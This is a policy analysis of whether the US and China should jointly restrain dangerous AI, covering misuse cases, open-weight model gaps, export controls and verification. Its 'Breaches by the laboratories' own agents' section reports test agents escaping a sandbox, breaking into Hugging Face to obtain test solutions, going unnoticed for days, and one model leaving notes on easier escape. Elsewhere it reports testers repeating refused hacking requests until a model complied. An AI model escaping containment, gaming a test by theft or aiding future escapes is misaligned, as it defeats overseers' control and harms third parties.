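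The participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and used models without their usual safety filters, which made the task easier than it would be for a terrorist. They also worked alone and had only eight weeks, which made it harder. The trial tested beginners, while a dangerous group might include trained scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and money in the 1990s, and its attempts to kill people with biological weapons still failed. AI could help a group like that more than it would help an undergraduate, because the group already has people who can carry out good advice.

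Most of the cases Anthropic has published involve scientists with links to a state. In May 2026 its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The researchers planned to work at a military institute on making the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic doesn't claim that they or the scientists in its other four biology cases meant harm. Such work can also lead to vaccines, and scientists may not know what their government wants it for, as happened in the Soviet weapons programme.

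The researchers had reached Claude through a platform that disguised their location. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and began using more permissive models for the questions Claude would refuse. Chan wants joint guidelines to prevent this safety arbitrage, though the customers here were state-linked researchers, not terrorists.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that some state-linked laboratories want American models for risky work. They can't show that states are the greater biological danger, because the search began with state institutions and could not have found a terrorist working alone.

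### Breaches by the laboratories' own agents

The break-in at Hugging Face came from an OpenAI test of how well two of its models could hack, not from a state or a criminal. OpenAI had switched off many of the models' safeguards to see their full ability. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the open internet.

The economist Kenneth Rogoff writes in *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments* that the models then used an unknown flaw in another company's software to get out of the sandbox. They broke into Hugging Face because, in OpenAI's account, its database held solutions to the test. The breach went unnoticed for days and apparently spread to a second company. One model reportedly left notes on how future systems could escape more easily.

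Rogoff concedes that the test was unrepresentative, because safeguards were missing, and that the models did no serious harm. The break-in still matters to the comparison because a criminal with the same skill would be alarming, as would one with the skill of the OpenAI agent that got into the Australian health data portal. If analysts recorded such cases as attacks by non-state actors because OpenAI is a private company, they would exaggerate the threat from gangs and the benefit of keeping models away from them. Better containment by the developer would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but an agreement about criminals would not have.

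### Cheap weapons and first strikes

Past incidents are a poor guide to harms that have never happened. In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been useful or have brought both benefits and harms, but one might be a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world has much stronger policing and global governance.

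Bostrom distinguishes several ways this could happen, and two of them bear on whether to restrain individuals or states. In one, which he calls "easy nukes", almost anyone can cause mass destruction. He asks what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Even if only one person in 100 million wanted to use such a weapon, about 80 people in a world of 8 billion would want to. Some would not fear death or prison, so the police would have to stop them before they acted.

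The other is a "safe first strike", in which only powerful governments have the weapon, but whichever attacks first can destroy its enemy without suffering much in return. Each has a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer peace. Policing individuals would not remove this danger, because it comes from governments. The remedy is to restrain governments, for example through an agreement they can verify or an authority strong enough to enforce one.

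AI could increase the danger from both individuals and states. If it let an untrained person produce a pandemic virus, the world would be close to Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, and joint restraint or compulsory screening of DNA orders would be the right kind of response. If it let one country find and disable all of another's nuclear weapons, Washington and Beijing would need to limit their own forces.

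Bostrom also considers accidents in which researchers cause a disaster because they didn't know their work was dangerous. This case is the closest match to the runaway agents, and preventing it means restraining the developers.

Measures that stop non-state actors can make it easier for states to do harm. Policing strict enough to catch every would-be mass murderer would require surveillance of nearly everyone. Bostrom imagines people wearing a device that constantly records what they do, and he accepts that a government could abuse such a system. The same powers would help a government persecute its critics or support an AI-enabled coup. His paper explains what the world would need if a technology made mass killing easy, but it provides no evidence that AI will be such a technology.

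### How much the share matters

The value of joint restraint depends on who does the harm. As an illustration, suppose the total expected harm from AI is 100, where expected harm means the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose also that joint restraint would prevent half of the harm that non-state actors do. It would then prevent 10 units of harm if they cause 20% of the total, and 40 if they cause 80%.

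Any extra harm that US-China cooperation allows governments to do must be subtracted from its benefits. Cooperation might, for example, help governments identify dissidents or leave only armies with access to the most capable models.

| Non-state actors' share of expected harm | Harm removed | Net benefit if states do 5 more | Net benefit if states do 15 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 5 | −5 |
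| 50% | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 35 | 25 |

The larger the share of AI harm that non-state actors cause, the more abuse by governments can increase before joint restraint by the US and China does more harm than good. If that share is small, a modest increase is enough. People who disagree about the main threat can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal.

Assuming that cooperation would halve non-state harm is also generous, because a gang can keep using any model it has already downloaded. Only the harm prevented beyond what the two governments could prevent separately should count as a benefit of cooperation. If separate national measures would already prevent 30% of non-state harm, acting together adds only 20 percentage points. The gain then falls from 10% to 4% of total harm when non-state actors cause a fifth of it, and from 40% to 16% when they cause four-fifths.

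The non-state share of harm depends heavily on rare disasters. If states now do 80 units of harm a year and non-state actors do 20, the non-state share is 20%. A 1% yearly chance that terrorists cause a pandemic worth 10,000 units would add 100 units of expected non-state harm and raise that share to 60%. A 0.1% chance would raise it to only about 27%. If the pandemic risk is 1% and there is also a 0.5% yearly chance that AI helps start a war between major powers worth 20,000 units, states' expected harm rises by 100 and the non-state share falls from 60% to 40%. These probabilities are invented, but changing them by a few tenths of a percentage point affects the share more than all the hacking and fraud in the companies' reports.

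### What data would fix the share

A register of incidents would settle the easier part of this question. It would record who was responsible, how confident investigators are about that, what the victims lost, and how much of the loss would have happened without AI. It would need separate entries for terrorism and for accidents with AI agents. It would also have to apply the same rules to governments as to everyone else, so that an unlawful surveillance system counted whether Iran or the United States built it.

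AI companies could improve the figures by examining a random sample of accounts and publishing how much misuse they find, as well as the striking cases. Hospitals, banks and police forces would also have to report attacks so that the figures cover misuse of open-weight models. Military uses would be harder to count because armies classify their records. Investigators would have to rely on court cases, leaks and legislative inquiries, so they would probably undercount states' uses of AI.

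Researchers need to repeat the biology trial with current models and more participants, including trained biologists as well as beginners. With success rates near 6%, they would need several hundred people in each group to detect even a doubling reliably. Similar trials in hacking could compare how much AI helps an amateur, a criminal gang and a professional military team.

Forecasters have to estimate the probability of a first AI-assisted pandemic or war, because incident registers only record past events. They could improve their estimates by studying near misses, such as terrorist plots that police stopped and false alarms between armies. Until those estimates are much narrower, nobody can say with confidence whether non-state actors account for closer to 20% or 80% of the expected harm.

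## Whether two governments control enough of the technology

The US and Chinese governments can keep a technology from non-state actors only if at least one of them controls it. That control is strong while a dangerous model stays on a company's servers, but mostly ends once somebody publishes the weights. Joint restraint is therefore most useful if both countries are far ahead of everyone else, since it achieves little if a developer in a third country could soon supply the same technology.

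### How a dangerous model reaches a gang

A gang that wants a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos could rent, steal or download one, or wait for another developer to copy one by distillation.

Renting access to a model takes the least effort, but the supplier can cut off that access at any time. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby describes a cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to steal people's data. When the companies learned of the attack, they ended it by cutting off the attackers' access. Washington can order American companies to do this, but it would need Beijing to give the same order to Chinese companies.

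Theft of a model's weights is hard to reverse because the weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can keep using the model. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A year later, an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model from the French company Mistral. Each government can make the laboratories on its own territory guard their weights better without needing the other's help, but it suffers if the other does this badly.

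Distillation mostly transfers abilities from one developer's model to another's, and a gang benefits when the second developer publishes its model. In September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The original developer can close accounts it catches distilling its model, but only the copying company's government can forbid the practice.

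Copies may also lack the most dangerous skills. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model at hacking but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if the original models refused to write attacks, leaving the copier few examples to learn from.

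Downloading is the most important route for the two governments to address, because nobody can recall a published model. Its safeguards may also fail. In tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, but the testers repeated their requests until it agreed. Only the government of the developer's country can close this route, and it has to act before the model is published.

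Some control remains even then, because the largest models need more hardware than most gangs own. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs a terabyte of memory, or about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A gang would probably rent those chips, and the government where the data centre is located could make its owner identify customers. This doesn't work for small models that run on a home computer. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that such models matched the performance of frontier ones within a year.

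### Who has the chips and the models

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that 75% of the computing power in their sample of about 500 AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China. These shares are rough, because the sample covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total and companies have built many data centres since. They also count computing power by location, which understates what Chinese companies can use, since some rent chips abroad.

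The remaining 10% of computing power is still significant. If half a dozen American companies split their country's share evenly, each would have about 12%, only slightly more than everyone outside the two countries combined. But that 10% is spread among many owners in many countries, and training a frontier model requires a great deal of computing power in one place.

Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese and three European. The United States and China together had almost 90% of the world total.

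China's government matters more than the US government for restricting open-weight models. Chinese laboratories provide nearly all the current ones, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. American companies also publish some, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so a limit would have to cover both countries.

Mistral, whose models include Large 4, is the best-known developer outside the two countries. Others are Cohere in Canada, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and LG and Naver in South Korea. All of them have published the weights of some models. Neither Washington nor Beijing can forbid this, though both could pressure them through access to chips or markets.

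A strict joint limit might also tempt developers to move abroad, though that doesn't always put them out of a government's reach. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, but Beijing had the sale reversed.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of how capable a model is. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points, so open models did not catch up over that period.

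AISI looked only at hacking. It gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks, from some a data analyst might manage to some that require an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the best of five months earlier. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older American model that was not the best of its time.

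AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result, judging GLM-5.2 equal at hacking to a closed model four months older and equal overall to one about six months older. Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, from October 2026, puts the best open model six to seven months behind.

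AISI warns that its figure covers only hacking, so nobody should use it to estimate when an open model could help make a virus. It also doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos. Counting four to seven months forward from April 2026 gives August to November, but Mythos was one of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and a larger jump may take longer to copy. On Epoch AI's October measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was level with the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos, assuming Epoch AI counts back from the release date.

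The true gap may be larger or smaller than these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. But AISI's testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined attacker might do slightly better.

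### What Beijing requires before release

Beijing has begun to reconsider open release but hasn't banned it. The commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Transpacifica discusses. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the risk that "non-state actors" would attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. That concern is close to the aim of the protocol Bessent announced in May.

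One part of the announcement took effect at once. A Chinese company must now register with the ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or lets a foreign owner take control of it, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It is less clear whether a company must register before posting weights online for anyone to download. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

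The draft would also require a licence to export the weights or source code of any model that meets one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it. ChinaTalk knows of no released Chinese model that reaches this, and the largest training runs used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It is among the world's top ten in certain rankings of performance, use, safety or efficiency. The draft doesn't name the rankings.

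These tests measure size and success more than danger. By ChinaTalk's count, no Z.ai model met either numerical test in October. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking on Epoch AI's measure, would therefore need a licence only if it appeared in a qualifying ranking.

The draft also exempts any technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release. According to Akin, this exemption covers even the items on the banned list, such as AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Open-source exports may also qualify for "automatic authorization", which could make a licence a formality. ChinaTalk points out that developers now have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

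Foreigners could still use the restricted models through websites and apps, so a gang could rent a Chinese model even if it couldn't download one. According to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, Beijing and the largest Chinese companies like this arrangement for commercial reasons, because it lets them keep valuable technology at home while selling access abroad. The arrangement would still help against criminals, since a Chinese company can close their accounts.

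The Standard reported that Beijing expected to adopt the rules by the end of the year. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described them as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases, though it isn't doing so now.

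Some companies are already taking precautions. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot made their newest models worse at attacking computers. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. A founder of a Chinese safety company told Ding and Anderson that leaving hacking material out of a model's training works fairly well but can't remove the risk completely.

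If more developers do this, the gap in hacking will partly reflect what Chinese companies choose to publish, and it could grow even while their best private models catch up. Washington has done less about open models. As of August, its voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

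### How much time a joint limit buys

Suppose an American laboratory builds a model with a dangerous skill and the US government forbids it to publish the weights. If Chinese developers publish an equally capable model six months later, the American ban has delayed public access to the skill by six months. If the Chinese government also forbids publication, a gang has to wait for the fastest developer outside both countries. If that developer takes 12 months, cooperation has added six months to the delay.

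The time that cooperation adds is the outsider's delay minus the Chinese delay, or nothing if the outsider is at least as fast.

| Chinese developers publish after | Fastest outsider publishes after | Cooperation adds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | Nothing |
| 9 months, because Beijing already delays releases | 12 months | 3 months |

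The six months in this example are close to what Epoch AI and AISI have measured. The 12 months are a guess, because their figures come from Chinese models and don't measure how far behind Mistral or Cohere is. The last row matters because of Announcement No. 48. If Beijing limits open releases for its own reasons, the gang still has to wait longer, but the first three months aren't the result of an agreement with Washington.

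Theft could shorten the time. If there were a 20% chance that somebody would steal the model's weights and post them online after seven months, cooperation would add an average of five months instead of six. Each laboratory that builds such a model is another place to steal it from.

A joint limit might also slow the outsiders down. Smaller developers learn from published models and often build on them, so they would lose most of their best material if Chinese companies stopped publishing. But they could still train their own models on the outputs of those that American and Chinese companies rent out.

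Washington and Beijing could gain more time by bringing the leading outsiders into the agreement. Mallaby suggests offering other countries their own kill switches for the models they rent, if each has a competent safety institute to operate them. This would protect a European company from an American president who might cut it off on a whim. If France joined on those terms and restrained Mistral, the limit would last until the next-fastest outsider caught up.

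### What defenders could do in that time

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time" for people who defend computer systems and have access to the best closed models.

Suppose a software maker needs two months to find and fix its software's flaws with such a model, and another month to send out the update. A hospital with old equipment and few technicians takes five more months to install everything, so it is safe after eight months. If only the American limit exists, the gang gets its model after six months and has two months to attack. With a joint limit of 12 months, the hospital finishes four months before the gang gets the model. A bank that installs updates within a week is safe either way, so the extra time from cooperation mostly helps the slowest defenders.

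Repairs can also help attackers. The Firefox browser's code is public, so an attacker can sometimes see a repair before users receive it. Researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers could use the extra months to shorten the wait between publishing a repair and delivering it to users. A new limit on publishing models wouldn't stop this kind of attack, since GLM-5.3 is already public.

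Limits on publication also deprive defenders of useful models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web. If the two governments kept future models of that kind private, the companies that own them would have to give access to hospitals, banks and software makers, ideally well before anyone else.

### Falling costs and smuggled chips

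Attacks with open models are already cheap. A long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far into the network, but a gang that attacks thousands of badly defended companies may not need a better one.

The computing power needed for training is also falling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a developer with half the computing power it needs could reach that level in about eight months without buying more chips, and one with a tenth of it could do so in a little over two years. The two governments can therefore delay the spread of any given skill, such as the ability to take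 over a company's network, but they can't prevent it permanently.

Smuggling could shorten the time that the two governments control enough of the technology. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, though the real number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. About 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 100 days, could carry out the 10^26 operations in Beijing's draft rules. That is about a fifth of the estimated total, but one developer would have to collect the chips and connect them properly, which is difficult when they arrive in small batches.

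If the chips help Chinese laboratories catch up in four months instead of six, an American limit alone becomes less useful and Beijing's agreement becomes more valuable. If they go to a developer in a third country, a joint limit stays effective for less time.

US authorities are still trying to close the gaps. Mint reports that they are investigating a chip executive for possible smuggling. Bessent has pointed to the Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed International, a company tied to the executive, on a trade blacklist. The US rule of November 2026 also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries, which could slow outsiders as well as Chinese companies.

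The United States may not be able to control the supply of AI chips to third countries alone for much longer. If Chinese chipmakers start to export large numbers of competitive AI chips, customers that the US turns away could buy from China instead. Chip controls would then need both governments, as controls on publishing model weights already do.

### What would settle the question

There is no figure for how far models from developers outside the United States and China trail on dangerous skills. A government institute such as AISI could measure this by testing each of these developers' best model every few months, using the same hacking tasks it gives American and Chinese models and separate tests for biology. It should include models whose weights are still private, since their owners could publish the weights at any time. The testers should also remove the safeguards and give the models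 some extra training, because attackers would do the same.

For each skill, the institute would record when a closed American or Chinese model first reached a certain score, when an outsider's model matched it, and what the outsider's model costs to run. Companies and police could add whether attackers in real cases had rented their models or downloaded them. If most attackers rent, governments can do a good deal through the companies even when the gap between the two dates is small, but if most run downloaded models, what governments can do depends almost entirely on who publishes the next ones.

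If the tests showed that the best outsider was six months or more behind the Chinese developers, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would give even a slow-moving hospital time to prepare. If the outsider was only a month or two behind, the two governments would gain little from an agreement unless it included the outsider's country.

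## Whether governments that distrust each other can cooperate

A joint limit on dangerous models works only if each government expects the other to keep to it. In the autumn of 2026, the two governments gave each other little reason to expect that. Washington accused leading Chinese developers of copying American models, and ten weeks later it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Beijing threatened to retaliate both times. Between the two disputes, the governments held their AI session in New York and agreed to set up the incident channel.

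### The distillation charge

On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of sending millions of requests to American models and training their own models on the answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the agencies' advisory, alleges that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and used resellers called "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from. It also alleges that when an American company blocked one route, software switched to another.

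The agencies add that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a weaker charge than saying it gave the orders. The advisory also contains mistakes. It dates DeepSeek's copying of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025. It also lists GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use, among the models Moonshot distilled. Beijing can cite these errors when it says the charge lacks evidence. But they don't clear the companies, and AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations before.

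The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but said in the same statement that China was still willing to hold government talks on AI.

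The dispute over distillation makes it harder for the two countries to share the patterns of behaviour that give attackers away, as Kyle Chan wants them to. American companies look for many of the same signs when they try to detect distillation, such as new accounts that immediately run at full capacity. If a company told Beijing how it had caught a gang, it might also teach Chinese developers how to avoid being caught. The advisory also recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which gives Chinese officials reason to doubt American models' answers.

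### The November chip rule

Since October 2023, American rules had banned the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but they didn't expressly mention renting out computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand therefore bought American chips and rented them to Chinese companies.

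The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is meant to end this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That is far less than a frontier training run needs. The rule also requires licences for certain advanced chips going to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, and covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers.

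A lot of Chinese computing power is at stake. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing from foreign data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

The way Washington introduced the rule probably damaged trust as much as its contents did. The Commerce Department now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, so a Chinese developer that believed it was obeying the old rule may have been breaking it for three years. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals. American officials had already complained, however, that too few rare earth magnets were arriving. Beijing said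 the rule went against understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

Mint reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Scott Bessent's department helped write the restrictions while he was leading the AI talks. Chinese officials could see this as bad faith. But an official who controls both the restrictions and the talks is better placed to make a trade than one who controls neither.

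Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Washington had planned for the rule to take effect. In September the American side had also kept chip controls out of its proposal for an incident alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). So far the two governments have kept talking about AI safety while fighting over AI technology. They give up little by talking, though, and it is less clear whether either would send the other a useful warning.

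### When it pays to share a warning

Suppose each government sometimes learns about an attack that could hurt the other, and must decide whether to share what it knows. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to Washington and the second is its value to Beijing. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for most of what follows.

| | Beijing shares | Beijing keeps quiet |
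|---|---|---|
| **Washington shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Washington keeps quiet** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Beijing shares, Washington gets 3 by sharing too and 2 by keeping quiet. The same is true for Beijing, so once both are sharing, neither gains by stopping. But mutual silence is also stable, because a government that starts sharing alone drops from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, Washington expects to do better by sharing if it thinks Beijing is more than 50% likely to share.

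Now suppose that a warning reveals a weakness worth exploiting. A government that receives a warning and sends none gets 4 instead of 2.

| | Beijing shares | Beijing keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Washington keeps quiet** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Washington now does better by keeping quiet whatever Beijing does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Beijing shares, and 1 instead of 0 if Beijing doesn't. Beijing is in the same position, so both keep quiet and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both shared. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring Washington about Beijing's intentions would not help, because Washington does better by keeping quiet either way.

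Both governments have behaved in ways that fit the second table. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report newly found flaws in network products to a ministry within 48 hours. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that Chinese state hackers might be using those reports, because the hackers had begun to exploit a larger number of previously unknown flaws. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited the flaw later used in the WannaCry attack for years before telling Microsoft about it.

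Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even with the payoffs in the second table. Suppose each government shares until the other cheats and then never shares again. Cheating gains 1 point today (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the arrangement has a 50% chance of continuing after each round, the expected number of later rounds is one, so the cheat expects to gain 1 point and lose 2. Sharing is then the better choice, provided that the other side notices the cheating. If the other side has less than a 50% chance of noticing, cheating is again the better choice. Secretly exploiting a flaw is hard to notice, so the content of a warning matters a great deal.

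The two governments could also try to turn the second game back into the first by making warnings less useful to an attacker. They could share the internet addresses a gang uses but leave out the flaw it exploits, or describe the flaw only once a repair is available. In an early warning, they might tell a hospital only to disconnect a certain machine.

### Why inspections are so rare

States seldom agree to inspections that would catch any cheating at once. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that such inspections ought to solve the problem of distrust, since neither side would need to trust the other. It argues that states reject them because an inspection good enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise may also show its rival how to attack it.

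In one model, a state might secretly build weapons and a rival wants to stop it. Without inspections, the rival has to rely on spies and satellites. A deal holds only if the reward for keeping it, multiplied by the chance of losing that reward, is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating.

Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, suppose a government that has agreed not to build a weapon would have a 10% chance of success if it tried. Success would be worth 60 and trying costs 1, so the expected gain is 5. Keeping the deal is worth 20, which the government loses if it succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if spies catch it trying. If spies catch 20% of failed attempts, the chance of losing the deal is 28% (10% plus a fifth of the other 90%). The expected loss is 5.6, so the government keeps the deal. If spies catch only 5%, the chance falls to 14.5% and the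 expected loss to 2.9, so the government cheats.

Inspectors could make cheating more likely to be detected. But if they also learned where the inspected state's air defences were weak, its rival might gain enough of an advantage to prefer attacking. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to deter cheating without revealing enough to invite an attack, and for many weapons no such level exists.

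Coe and Vaynman test this against three sets of cases, whose arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The world took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits that nobody inspected. The most successful limits of that period covered the largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow also mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own.

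### Applying this to AI

The trade-off affects some AI promises much more than others.

| Promise | How the other government could check it | What the check might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish dangerous weights | Watch the internet, then download and test any new model | Almost nothing secret |
| To test models before release | See the test results, or watch the test | Unreleased abilities and the sender's knowledge of attacks |
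| To guard unpublished weights | Inspect the laboratory's security | How to steal the weights |
| To report serious incidents | Compare reports with what victims say later | Unrepaired flaws and ways of detecting intruders |

A ban on publishing dangerous weights resembles the limits on warships because everyone can see a breach, which is an important advantage of the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. But detection comes too late to undo the harm, since people will already have copies. The two governments need evidence in advance that developers test their models and will withhold dangerous ones, and this evidence is much more sensitive.

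Incident reports have a different weakness, because a government can check what a report contains but can't directly tell what its rival left out. If an attack on a Chinese port became public months after an American company had detected it, Beijing might assume that Washington had hidden it, even if the company had never told Washington.

Some recent verification methods could reveal less. In a 2025 paper, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six partly independent ways to verify AI agreements, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor what groups of chips are doing, and channels for employees to report violations. A monitoring device could, for example, confirm that a data centre was answering customers' requests and not training a new model, without passing on the requests. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested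 some of this equipment.

Another method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data secret even from the computer's owner. One government could put its test of hacking ability inside, and a foreign company could add its model. Only the score would come out, so the company wouldn't see the questions and the government wouldn't see the model's weights. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a small, old model. But the score itself may need to be kept secret if it shows that an unreleased model is unusually good at attacking power grids. China would also have to believe that the chip's maker, probably an American company, had not given itself a way to look inside.

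The American and Chinese governments have little trust in each other. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors that allowed remote control. Nvidia denied that they did. In December 2025 the company said it had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Washington sees such software as a way to catch smugglers, but Chinese officials may see it as a way to report the location of their data centres to an American company.

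The November 2026 rule depends on a less technical check. Chip exporters are expected to obtain and keep records showing that foreign data centres have checked who their customers are and who owns those customers. The same records could help investigators find a gang that rents chips to run a large open-weight model. Each government could search the records in its own territory and tell the other only when it found a match.

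The least intrusive methods are the most useful for joint restraint in the near future. Either government can test published models without the other's permission, and each can share summaries of its own checks. Hardware that would let them supervise each other's laboratories is still mostly at the research stage.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The closest precedent is a September 2015 agreement on hacking, in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to benefit its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime promptly, and set up a hotline and regular meetings of ministers.

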